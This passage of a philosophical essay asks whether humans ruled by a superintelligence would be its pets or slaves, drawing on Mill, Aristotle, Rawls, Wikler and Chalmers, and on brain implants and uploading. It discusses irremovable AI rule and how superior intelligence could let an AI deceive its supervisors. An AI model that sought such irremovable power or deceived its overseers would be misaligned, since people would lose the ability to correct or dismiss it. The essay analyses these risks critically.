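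Mill's own idea that choice is evidence shows why this matters. A vote in favour of the machine is good evidence only if people would probably have voted differently had its rule been bad for them:

odds that its rule is good, after a yes vote = odds before × P(yes if good) ÷ P(yes if bad)

Suppose there is a 90% chance that people would vote yes if the machine's rule was good for them, and a 30% chance if it was bad. A yes vote would then triple the odds that its rule is good. But if the machine was persuasive enough to win 99% of the time in either case, a yes vote would not change the odds.

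A vote held before the machine existed would therefore be worth more than one held afterwards. Even then, the companies hoping to build it would have a stake in the result. Mill saw a similar problem in the owners of gambling houses, who profit from encouraging people to do something that may be bad for them. He found considerable force in the argument that people should make these choices with as little of that persuasion as possible, but he could not decide how far the law should go.

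Choosing an arrangement also does less to justify it when the alternatives are terrible. If people had to choose between becoming pets and extinction, nearly everyone would choose to be a pet, and they would be right. The war captives Patterson describes also preferred slavery to death. Their choice showed that slavery was better than dying, but they still had grounds for complaint against the person who had given them only those two options.

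### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Even a well-informed choice between good alternatives may not settle the matter if nobody can reverse it. Mill noted that the law in most civilised countries would not enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, and he thought the law was right. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." We respect people's choices because they value their liberty and usually know what suits them. A man who sells himself gives up every later choice, so his staying with his master is no evidence that he wants to stay. The reason for respecting his choices therefore does not support letting him sell himself.

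Frank Lovett argues in *Mill on Consensual Domination* that Mill's argument against voluntary slavery fails if the master is kind. Mill describes freedom as pursuing our own good in our own way. Lovett interprets this as negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and a kind master's slave may lose very little of that. The same objection applies to a friendly superintelligence, which would be a kind master. Some libertarians, including Nozick, think that people should in principle be free to sell themselves into slavery.

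Lovett prefers Pettit's definition, under which the slave loses his freedom at the moment of sale. That repairs the argument, but not for people who reject the definition, such as Kramer.

Mill's position also looks paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, quotes Mill's principle that nobody may force a man to do something because it would be better for him or make him happier. Refusing to let a man sell himself seems to violate that principle. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Preventing the sale protects the man's future freedom but overrides his autonomy.

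Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, allowed less interference than Mill's rule about slavery seems to require. As Arneson summarises him, the state may stop people from harming themselves only if they are not really acting voluntarily, or while it finds out whether they are. That would justify a long delay and many searching questions before humanity handed over power, but it would not justify stopping people for their own good if they still wanted to go ahead.

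Mill has a good reply, which is that his rule does not stop anyone from serving a master. A man can work for nothing and obey every order for as long as he likes, but the courts won't force him back if he leaves. He loses only the power to bind his later self, whose wishes he cannot know in advance. Mill also cites the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal service should bind people only for a limited time. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money. So he would let people choose to be looked after, as long as they could later change their minds.

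No court could release people from a superintelligence that refused to let them go, whatever it had promised. People might also be unable to manage without it. Mill worried about a state that employed all the ablest people, because everyone else would lack the practical experience to criticise it. He thought even a revolution would change little, since the new ruler would need the same officials. He wrote that the Russian Czar could send any one of his officials to Siberia but could not govern without them. People with the right to dismiss a superintelligence would similarly depend on it if they had forgotten how to run a power station.

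### People who did not choose

Mill thought people should be free to make joint decisions about matters that concern only themselves. Monks can promise to obey an abbot without affecting the village next door. But a superintelligence with power over the whole world would also rule people who had not chosen it. Even if 90% of the world's people voted for it, more than 800 million others would get a master they did not want.

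Democracies also impose decisions on people who voted against them. The losing side can accept this partly because it can campaign to reverse the decision, and sometimes succeeds. It could not hope to reverse a decision to install a ruler that nobody could remove.

The machine could let dissenters live by themselves, much as Tegmark's benevolent dictator lets religious people have their own sector. This would spare them much interference, and it may be the fairest offer such a ruler could make. But the machine would still rule them, because it would have to stop them from building a rival and could change the boundaries or the rules at any time.

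Choosing to be looked after would also affect people born later. Locke argued that a father cannot make an agreement that binds his children, and slavery that passes from parent to child seems wrong even to many people who would let adults sell themselves. Mill wrote that both parents have obligations to the children their relationship produces, and he considered it a crime against a child to create it without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence".

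Defenders of the machine can say that children born under its care would have much better chances than that. Nobody consents to the society they are born into, after all, and most societies have been far worse. They can also use an argument from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policy changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a century of machine rule, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. They could hardly complain that it had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

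These replies may show that the machine would not harm later generations, but they do not show that those generations would have agreed to it. David Hume argued in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that constitutions and laws should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could govern itself. Hardly any country has gone that far, but most let later generations amend the constitution they inherit, an option that people born under an irremovable machine would not have.

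If these people are like De Brigard's students, many of them would want to keep the life they knew. Their preference would be a strong reason not to take the machine away against their will. It would not justify their ancestors' decision to make the machine impossible to remove, because that decision would have helped to produce the preference.

### Doctors, pilots and carers

These objections will sound like a luxury to many people. A mother whose child is dying of malaria has almost no influence over how the world is run, and she might happily give up what little she has for a cure. Most people already live with decisions made by officials, employers and bankers they have never met. Everyone also depends on the care of others as a child, and many people do again before they die.

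The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and needs lifelong care, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependence is a normal part of human life and not a disgrace. She objects that theories which picture society as an agreement between independent adults leave out both the people who need care and those who provide it. She also argues that unequal power amounts to domination only when people use it against others' interests and without a legitimate purpose. By that definition, a kind superintelligence would not dominate the humans it looked after.

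Adults defer to experts too, often sensibly. Krook cites insurance data showing that Waymo's self-driving cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Someone who insists on driving despite such figures endangers other people as well as himself. If a superintelligence were better than humans at everything, refusing its help might seem just as stubborn.

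People can't always stop relying on an expert whenever they like. Passengers cannot dismiss a pilot in mid-air, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot dismiss the surgeon. Their position is acceptable because the expert's control soon ends and covers very little. The pilot decides how to fly for a few hours, but the passengers chose where to go, and the pilot has no say in what they do there. They could have taken a train or another airline. If the pilot turns up drunk, the airline can replace him.

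Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. An ordinary self-driving car takes over the steering, but this one has also decided that the party is not worth the risk. That decision depends on what matters to the owner, and she may be a better judge of that than the car. A superintelligence that ran everything would also make such decisions about people's work, health and families.

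Kittay's daughter is a harder case, because she will depend on others for almost everything all her life and cannot end that dependence. But outsiders can step in, as they can for any ward, though not always quickly. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, mostly controlled by her father, before a court ended it in 2021. Kittay also stresses that carers need support themselves, whereas a superintelligence might not need anyone.

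Sesha's dependence comes from her disability, and nobody chose it for her. Kittay gives excellent reasons for respecting people who need care, but those reasons don't show that people who can run their own lives should give up that ability.

### What people could lose besides freedom

Mill thought some things were worth doing oneself even if officials could do them better. Jury service was one of his examples, because it gives citizens practice in judgement and takes them beyond their private concerns. People who left everything to a superintelligence would lose that practice, and might also lose the satisfaction of achieving anything.

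Bostrom considers this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is about life in a "solved world" where technology can do nearly everything. Machines would do all the paid work, and he thinks much of what people now do in their free time could also lose its point. There would be little reason to go to the gym if a drug made people just as fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains. Parents might wonder whether a robot would raise their children better than they could.

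He is still fairly hopeful. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to use a club to get a ball into a hole instead of carrying it there. Some purposes also require a particular person. For example, a machine cannot honour someone's ancestors on their behalf.

People still play chess and care who wins, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. This suggests that people can value an activity that machines do better. But a cancer researcher, unlike a chess player, thinks other people need her to succeed, so a game would be a poor substitute for her work if she wanted to be useful.

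This loss would come from the machine's abilities, no matter who controlled it. A superintelligence that obeyed every order and could be switched off at any time would make the cancer researcher just as redundant. The people controlling it could keep some of the work for themselves, but they would find that hard to defend to patients waiting for a cure.

A cure for cancer is equally good whoever discovers it, but a share in deciding the future depends on who is in charge. People may want to decide for themselves whether to live for a thousand years, redesign their children's minds or settle other planets, even if a machine would choose more wisely. Bostrom largely sets aside who would govern his solved world. Each person's share in such decisions would be about one part in eight billion, so the mother of the sick child would be sensible to trade hers for a cure. But if everyone did the same,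 humanity would have no say left.

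## Whether equal intelligence makes the comparisons irrelevant

The mother of the sick child would give up her say to a machine that knows far more than she does. An AGI only as intelligent as she is would have less to offer in return. It might be her colleague, her rival or her friend, and there seems to be no reason to call her its pet.

### The objection, and who comes close to making it

The equal-intelligence objection has three steps:

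1. Pets and slaves are subordinate because they are less intelligent than their owners.
2. Humans and AGIs can have the same level of intelligence.
3. So if they do, humans will not be the AGIs' pets or slaves, and the comparisons are irrelevant.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in this form. But people often assume its first step, as Musk did when he proposed adding a digital layer to his brain to avoid life as a house cat. Sparrow comes close to the argument when he writes that people cannot have "a relationship of equals" with a superintelligence because they will not be its equals. But he worries mainly about the power that superior intelligence would bring, so he could accept that two equally intelligent parties might still be master and slave.

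Mawhorter (2025), in *The Hypocrisy of “AI Alignment” Talk*, shares the hope behind the objection. He says he would welcome AI "comrades" but not AI overlords or AI slaves. He defines an AGI as an AI that can reason, make and carry out complex plans on its own initiative, and discuss them with others. He thinks any such being would deserve the same rights as other sentient beings, so he says that people who expect AGIs to do all the work while humans live at ease are advocating slavery. That charge makes sense only if humans can enslave beings as intelligent as themselves, which the objection denies.

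The objection's first step has to mean that a lack of intelligence is the *only* thing keeping pets and slaves where they are. If something else also keeps them there, equal intelligence may not free them. The objection is still attractive because it explains why people make these comparisons. Shannon and Musk were imagining machines far more intelligent than humans, and nobody would have thought of dogs if the machines had been about as intelligent as we are.

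### Slaves were as intelligent as their owners

Slavery did not depend on owners being more intelligent than their slaves. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus spent his youth as the slave of one of Nero's secretaries. Roman families also bought educated Greeks to teach their sons, so some owners chose slaves because they knew more than the family did.

People usually became slaves in ways that didn't depend on their intelligence, such as capture in war or birth to a slave mother. Under a Virginia law of 1662, children were slave or free according to their mother's status. A planter could therefore have one son by his wife and another by a slave, and the first could inherit the second as property. When an owner freed a slave, the slave's status changed without any change in his intelligence.

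Owners knew that slaves could learn. In its 1830–31 session, the North Carolina legislature banned teaching slaves to read and write, saying this tended to "excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and lead to rebellion. The legislators would not have needed the ban if they had thought slaves incapable of reading. They made an exception for arithmetic, evidently because slaves who could count were useful to them.

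Equal intelligence does not protect anyone from slavery if equipment and organisation were enough to enslave people of equal intelligence. European slave traders had ocean-going ships, guns and credit, which came from knowledge that their captives mostly lacked. One could use this to defend the first step as a claim about groups instead of individuals, but a person doesn't have to be more intelligent than his captives to hold them at gunpoint.

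### Aristotle and the missing gap

In *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are as inferior to others as the body is to the soul, and that they are slaves by nature and better off under a master. He thought a natural slave has "just reason enough to know that there is such a faculty" but cannot use it, while other animals do not perceive reason at all. According to House Divided's *Aristotle on Slavery*, the theory held that a more rational master would understand the slave's interests better than the slave did, so both would benefit.

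1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) points out that Aristotle put slaves in a subcategory of human beings, and that defenders of slavery have seldom denied the humanity of slaves outright. It also explains that he thought of slaves as tools that free their owner to spend his time as a citizen and a thinker. This helps to explain why he needed slaves to have enough reason to be useful as stewards but too little to do without a master.

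Actual slaves did not fit Aristotle's description, and he partly admitted it. He wrote that nature means to give slaves and free men different bodies but often fails, and that souls are harder to judge by sight than bodies. He also accepted that some people were slaves only because they had lost a war. Later in the *Politics* he recommended offering all slaves their freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were better off as slaves.

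Borçin (2024), in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*, notes that scholars disagree about what the slave's "nature" is, and that the intellectual achievements of non-Greeks have figured in the debate. Aristotle described the peoples of Asia as intelligent and inventive, but said they lacked spirit and so were always subjects or slaves. He may have meant that a natural slave can be good at a craft and still be unable to plan a whole life. This reading makes the theory more consistent but almost impossible to test, since a slave is never allowed to plan his own life.

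His theory remained influential for centuries. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used it to defend the conquest of the Americas, and the friar Bartolomé de las Casas replied by describing the cities, arts and governments of the people Spain had conquered. In the United States, the 1840 census seemed to show that free Black people in the North were about ten times as likely to be insane as Black people in the South. John C. Calhoun, the secretary of state, cited the figures as evidence that Black people could not cope with freedom. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, found errors in the census, including towns where the number of Black residents recorded as insane was higher than the total number of Black residents.

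In each of these cases, some people already had power over others, and they or their supporters then looked for a difference to justify it. If equal intelligence had been impossible to deny, they could have looked for some other difference. Mawhorter's example is the doctrine that indigenous Americans had no souls. He overstates how far the churches accepted it. Pope Paul III declared in 1537 that indigenous Americans were truly human and that nobody should take away their liberty. But colonists went on forcing them to work, so even the pope's declaration gave them little protection.

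### Pets and understanding

The first step is more plausible for pets, because a dog's limited understanding helps to explain why it has no part in running the household. A dog cannot read a tenancy agreement, follow a debate about the household budget or understand why it has to go to the vet. Its owner could not share those decisions with it, and if she let it do as it liked, it might run into the road.

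The gap in intelligence between people and dogs does not explain why dogs are pets. Wolves do as well as dogs or better on some tests of problem-solving, and pigs learn quickly, but most wolves live wild and most pigs live on farms. These animals understand about equally little of human affairs, and people decided which to keep in the house, which to eat and which to leave alone. A lack of understanding keeps an animal out of human decisions, but the animal becomes a pet only if someone owns it as one.

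Mikhail Bulgakov's novel *Heart of a Dog*, written in 1925, imagines what might happen if the gap in intelligence between pet and owner closed. A Moscow surgeon turns a stray dog into a man by giving it a dead man's glands. The man acquires identity papers and a job, demands his share of the surgeon's flat and denounces him to the authorities. He is no longer a pet, but the surgeon can still operate on him and eventually turns him back into a dog. The man's intelligence gave him a claim to run his own life and, for a while, the ability to do so, but it did not protect him from someone who could alter him.

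### What equal intelligence would change

These examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that equal intelligence would remove the usual excuse for ruling others and one of the main sources of the power to do so.

One excuse for ruling others is that the ruler knows better. Aristotle used it to justify slavery, and Mill, despite his defence of liberty, used it to justify ruling people he called barbarians. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it aimed to improve them and succeeded, and that liberty applied only once people could improve through free and equal discussion. A superintelligence could make almost the same argument about humans, but an AGI of human intelligence could not honestly do so, because it would have no general advantage in judgement.

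Removing an excuse for slavery can make a practical difference. Many people doubted that Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston, could have written her poems, so her book appeared in 1773 with a statement from the governor and other prominent men vouching for her. Her owner freed her within weeks of its publication, at the request of her friends in England. But slavery in Massachusetts lasted another decade, so the evidence of her intelligence did far more for her than for other slaves.

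Superior intelligence also helps one party control another, because the cleverer party can deceive the other and predict what it will do. People supervising an AGI no cleverer than themselves would have a fair chance of noticing if it tried to deceive them. That would be much better than the situation Yudkowsky describes. But equal intelligence would not remove every cause of control, since slaveholders were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved.

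### Four kinds of equality

"Equal" can mean at least four things. Two parties have equal intelligence if they are about equally good at intellectual work. They have equal moral status if their interests and claims count equally for their own sake. They have equal standing if law and society recognise neither as the other's inferior, and equal power if neither can control the other. Two parties can be equal in any one of these ways and unequal in the other three.

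| Pair | Equal intelligence? | Equal moral status? | Equal standing? | Equal power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an equally clever AI that feels nothing and belongs to a company | Yes | No, if moral status requires feelings | No | No |
| A king and a slave's newborn baby | No | Yes | No | No |
| A person and a simple robot that the law and the public treat as a full citizen | No | No | Yes | No |
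| A hiker with a rifle and a grizzly bear | No | No, on most people's view | No | Roughly |
| A slave and an owner of the same intelligence | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some of these classifications are disputable. Mawhorter would not accept that an AI could match a person's reasoning and planning without being sentient, and some philosophers think a bear's pain matters as much as a hiker's. The robot example is partly real, because Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot, Sophia, a citizen. The announcement was mostly publicity, but if the country had meant it, Sophia would have had a citizen's rights while its makers could still switch it off.

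The words "pet" and "slave" mainly describe standing and power. The owner and slave in the last row are equal in intelligence and moral status, but the owner still gives the orders. So people could still be slaves even if the second step of the objection is true. Conversely, the bear is not a pet, even though it is far less intelligent than the hiker and has no rights it could enforce in court.

### Whether equal status needs equal intelligence

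The objection also seems to assume that a difference in intelligence would justify a difference in status. Thomas Jefferson rejected that assumption in an 1809 letter to the French bishop Henri Grégoire, although he owned slaves all his adult life and had doubted in print that Black people were as intelligent as white people. He wrote that Black people's degree of talent, whatever it was, was no measure of their rights. Isaac Newton understood more than other people, Jefferson argued, but that did not make him lord of their persons or property.

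Most people now agree with Jefferson about Newton, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. If people have rights that dogs lack because they can reason, it might seem that those who reason better should have more of them. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, tried to avoid this conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the idea of a *range property*, which a thing has completely if it falls anywhere within a certain range. His example is a point inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (0, 0), a point (x, y) is inside it when

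x² + y² < 1

Rawls thought that people are equal in the way that all points inside a circle are equally inside it. In a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the point (0.9, 0) is much closer to the edge than the centre is, but it is no less inside. Similarly, he thought that anyone with at least a minimum ability to have a plan for their own life and a sense of justice has a full claim to just treatment, and that having more of either ability does not increase the claim.

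On this view, people and a superintelligence could have the same status if both were inside the circle. Equal intelligence would be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An AGI might match humans at every intellectual task and still be outside the circle because it had no sense of justice.

Critics ask why anyone should care about being inside the circle when the abilities that put people there come in degrees. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Ian Carter (2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents and not looking inside to measure their abilities. For example, a clerk at a polling station checks that a voter is on the register and hands him a ballot paper. Testing him on economics first would be insulting, even if he passed.

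This is compatible with some people being cleverer than others. Carter says in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) that the underlying differences are real, but that societies construct people's status and should base it on the range property alone. But people constantly have to measure each other's abilities, for example when they mark exams or hire pilots. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter responds to Christopher Nathan's criticism that the theory might absurdly rule out such judgements. One possibility he considers is that only the state has to treat citizens as opaque. Another is that individuals must do so too, but only for the basic abilities that make someone an agent, while the state must also ignore some further abilities.

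A teacher can therefore fail a student in physics without treating him as a lesser person. But a machine intelligent enough to run a country would probably know everyone's abilities even without trying to learn them, because it would need to predict what people would do. At most, we could ask it not to let this knowledge affect their rights, as a decent doctor doesn't let her knowledge of a patient's bad habits affect how politely she treats him. Carter gives the machine a reason to agree, but it wouldn't have to accept that reason.

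### Beings above the threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan considers in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) whether drugs or genetic changes could produce people with a higher moral status than everyone else. He doubts it because he thinks everyone who reaches the threshold for being a person has the same moral status, however far above it they are. If he is right about enhanced humans, it is hard to see why a superintelligence would have a higher moral status than humans.

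Some improvements don't raise the question of whether a person's life is worth more. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour. This would be a radical change, but nobody would seriously argue that it made the runner's life worth more. Those who think intelligence is different have to explain why, and they usually point out that humans themselves cite intelligence when they put their own interests above those of animals.

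In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses human beings who are conscious but who, from birth, have neither the abilities nor the potential to surpass the most intelligent animals. (Kittay has questioned what it means to suppose that there are such people.) Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody suggests killing a human being with fewer abilities than the chimpanzee, even to save several others. McMahan says that no one has yet reconciled these beliefs.

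If humans rank above chimpanzees because they reason better, a superintelligence that reasons far better than humans might claim to rank above them. If humans put themselves first because they owe more to their own species, machines might claim that they owe more to other machines.

Buchanan's threshold would block the first of these claims, but the threshold has to fall somewhere. When McMahan discusses abortion, he says it would be "highly serendipitous" if a line on the scale of mental ability happened to separate conscious fetuses from most cognitively limited people. It would be at least as lucky if the only line that mattered lay just below ordinary humans. Rawls can reply that the ability to plan a life and to give and expect justice is special. That seems right, but a superintelligence might have some further ability that it considered just as special and that people might not be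 able to understand.

Humans can't easily claim the status of a superintelligence on the basis of their potential. People often say that babies have a higher status than animals because they will one day be able to reason, an argument McMahan discusses. By the same reasoning, people whom technology could make superintelligent might claim the status of a superintelligence before they are enhanced. But then a dog that technology could make as intelligent as a human would have a similar claim to the status of a person, which hardly anyone will accept.

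Some philosophers base moral status on having interests rather than on passing a threshold. On their view, equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them, but a being with much more to gain or lose could win nearly every dispute. People might therefore keep equal moral status and still do very badly. For example, if a superintelligence got more out of an hour's electricity than a whole town did, the town might have to go without, even though no one had treated its people as inferior.

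### Wikler's farm

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, raises the possibility in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015) that the cleverest might be entitled to govern even if everyone had the same moral status. Most people think adults have a right to set up political systems that children may not take part in and that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot follow. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right to replace human politics with a system that ordinary people could not follow.

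The American philosopher Daniel Wikler thinks such a claim could succeed. In *Future Incompetence*, Hanson (2009) quotes at length from Wikler's chapter in the book *Human Enhancement*. Wikler starts by observing that people with mild intellectual disabilities often manage well on certain farms but not in a city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself, with contracts, timetables and forms that most people can handle. Humane societies take away some of the rights of people with such disabilities to protect them from harm, while trying to leave them as much freedom as possible.

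Wikler next imagines that some people, but not all, become much more intelligent. They would arrange society to suit themselves, and everyone else would become incompetent in it. He asks whether the more intelligent would be entitled to take away other people's rights for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." He also wonders whether people should be suspicious of such guardians, or whether the arrangement would seem unfair to them only because, for once, they were the ones losing their rights. The economist Hanson recommends the case as a test for anyone who thinks superior intelligence justifies ruling other people's lives.

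*Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a classical liberal reply. Liberals may let competent people restrict the liberties of those who are not, but on this argument the unenhanced would keep their protection, however clever the majority became. This works if the threshold for competence is fixed, like the edge of Rawls's circle, but Wikler's farm suggests that it moves. Someone who could manage her money in 1990 may struggle now that her bank has closed its branches and moved its services to an app, even though her abilities are the same. To protect people, liberals would also have to limit how far the cleverest can redesign the world around everyone else.

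Wikler's argument also depends on whether societies treat people with intellectual disabilities fairly now. The United Nations adopted a convention in 2006 that recognises the equal legal capacity of people with disabilities and requires governments to support them in using it. A man who finds a tenancy agreement confusing might then have someone explain it to him, but he would still sign it himself. If that is the right way to treat him, people could likewise ask a superintelligence to explain its proposals and leave the decision to them. Some proposals might be impossible to explain, but the superintelligence would have to try before it decided for them.

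An AGI of human intelligence could not use Wikler's argument in its original form, because people could learn to cope with any society that it understood. This is probably the best point for the equal-intelligence objection. But a society can also become unmanageable for people if it moves too fast. If a government office issued new regulations every minute, citizens as intelligent as its staff would soon need someone to look after their affairs.

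## How humans and machines might come to equal intelligence, and for how long

The equal-intelligence objection also depends on its second step, that humans and AGIs can be equally intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world with more intelligent machines. Humans could die out, live apart from the machines (perhaps with one side or both in a virtual world), live alongside them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves, which he calls integration.

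Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, prefers integration to isolation or inferiority. He thinks isolation would mean ignoring progress elsewhere, as an isolationist country does. Inferiority might be unworkable because the machines would think so much faster than people, and it could make people's lives far less significant. He would find inferiority more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but even then he would much rather people and AI were "peers".

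A difference in speed alone does not seem to make a shared life unworkable, since a tortoise can live for decades in a family's garden. His worry about significance is more serious and close to what bothers people about becoming pets. That worry gives people a reason to want equality, but it doesn't show that they can have it.

All four outcomes assume that machines have already overtaken humans. People could try to prevent this and reach equality by holding AI at about the human level, enhancing human brains, or running human minds as software.

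### Holding AI at about the human level

Companies train advanced AI by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, which only a few firms make. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments use this bottleneck. Companies would have to report how much computation they use, and the law would cap how much they could use to train a system and to run it. Security features in the chips, like those in phones, could help to enforce the caps. Anyone who built a system that combined high autonomy, broad abilities and superior intelligence would also be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful.

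Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to build "Tool AI" rather than machines that are people's equals. Tool AI could be extremely capable as long as it did not combine all three of those properties. A program that designed drugs better than any chemist but did nothing else would be acceptable. People would be neither equal nor inferior to it, just as they are neither equal nor inferior to a microscope. His plan would keep humans from becoming pets by not building machines that could own them. He accepts that humanity might one day decide to build more independent systems, but only deliberately and once it knew how to do so safely.

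A government could use the same caps to allow AGI but stop it from becoming superintelligent. The main difficulty is that computation is only a rough guide to intelligence. When researchers find more efficient methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable system, so regulators would have to keep lowering the caps. Before anyone trained a system, they would also have to guess how intelligent it would be.

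Countries would also be tempted to cheat, because one that went slightly over the limit would have the most intelligent machines in the world. Aguirre compares his plan to the control of nuclear weapons, which has slowed their spread but not stopped it. That spread has not ended the balance between the other nuclear states, but a single secret superintelligence might end equality for everyone.

### Connecting brains to computers

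Musk proposed improving humans so that they would not become a superintelligence's house cats. His company Neuralink makes an implant with fine threads that a robot inserts into the brain. The threads record the activity of neurons, and software turns the recordings into computer commands. Musk thinks people communicate too slowly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he asks listeners to imagine communicating clearly "at 10, or 100, or 1,000 times faster than normal".

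In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will link the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud, so that people do part of their thinking there. Drugs and genetic changes might also make people more intelligent, but a genetically enhanced baby would need about twenty years to grow up.

Bostrom doubts that brain implants will help healthy people much. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he points out that surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and that people can already get most of the same benefits, such as internet access, from devices outside the body. The eye can send the brain nearly ten million bits of information a second, and the hard part is making sense of it. A faster connection would not help with that unless the brain also became faster.

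People would still have to think of what to say if they could get information out of the brain faster, which Musk could say is his main concern because output is much slower than input. A thousand times an ordinary conversational speed of 140 words a minute is 140,000 words a minute, and nobody can compose or read that many words, about the length of a long novel, in a minute.

So far, implants have helped people with paralysis use computers. Neuralink announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants. By late November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental and does not cure paralysis (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

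Neuralink measures how well people control a cursor in bits per second, a score that combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets on a screen. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Neuralink's best participant has reached 11.32, about 13% above the top of that range. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that this is the company's own result and that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods.

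Typing with a brain implant is still slower than speech. Some Neuralink participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation. In the BrainGate trial, a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the other participant, who had the progressive nerve disease ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly.

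Other developers are working on faster implants and ways to avoid surgery. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but that figure measures how much information the device collects, not how well a person can use it. Meta has trained AI to work out what people are typing from the magnetic fields their brains produce. However, its nine volunteers each had to spend ten hours in a brain scanner and still typed with their hands, so the system was not yet a practical replacement for a keyboard.

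These devices can transform the life of someone who cannot move or speak, but they restore abilities that most people already have. None of these projects was intended to make anyone more intelligent. The closest match to Kurzweil's prediction is a prototype that lets one Neuralink participant use his thoughts to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries them out on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has not published figures on the prototype's accuracy or reliability.

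Even if the prototype worked perfectly, it would not make him as intelligent as Grok, just as phoning a lawyer does not make a client a lawyer. Kurzweil would say that the connection will eventually be so close that the machine's thinking becomes the person's own. But if the machine supplied nearly all of the intelligence, it would be hard to say how the human brain had caught up.

### Running human minds as software

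Chalmers expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains altogether. They would do this by *uploading*, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer.

Chalmers describes three ways uploading might work. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, record every neuron and connection layer by layer, and build a computer model from the results. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would attach themselves to neurons, learn what each one does and take over from it, until none of the original neurons was left. Nondestructive uploading would use a scanner precise enough to record a living brain without damaging it. In 2010, Chalmers did not think such a scanner was close.

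All three would be extremely difficult. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also does not by itself show how each neuron behaves.

If uploading worked, it would be the clearest example of equal intelligence. An accurate copy of an ordinary woman's brain, running at its original speed, would be an artificial mind exactly as intelligent as she was. Chalmers argues that such a copy is possible because the brain is a machine, and a computer can in principle imitate any machine closely enough to reproduce what it does. For this argument he measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the copy would count as intelligent even if it felt nothing. If he is right, the second step of the objection is true in principle. But the equality might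 not last, because the copy's owner could run it faster the next day, and Chalmers himself wants people to enhance their minds after uploading.

Anyone thinking of being uploaded would also want to know whether the copy would be conscious. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before and keep saying she was conscious. Her consciousness might vanish when one tiny part was replaced, fade while she insisted nothing had changed, or stay as it was. He finds the first two very hard to believe, so he concludes that the finished upload would be conscious.

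But people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual part of the brain sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that these patients walk into furniture, whereas the woman in his example would function perfectly. That is a real difference, but it would not persuade philosophers such as John Searle, who think reproducing what a brain does is not enough to produce a mind.

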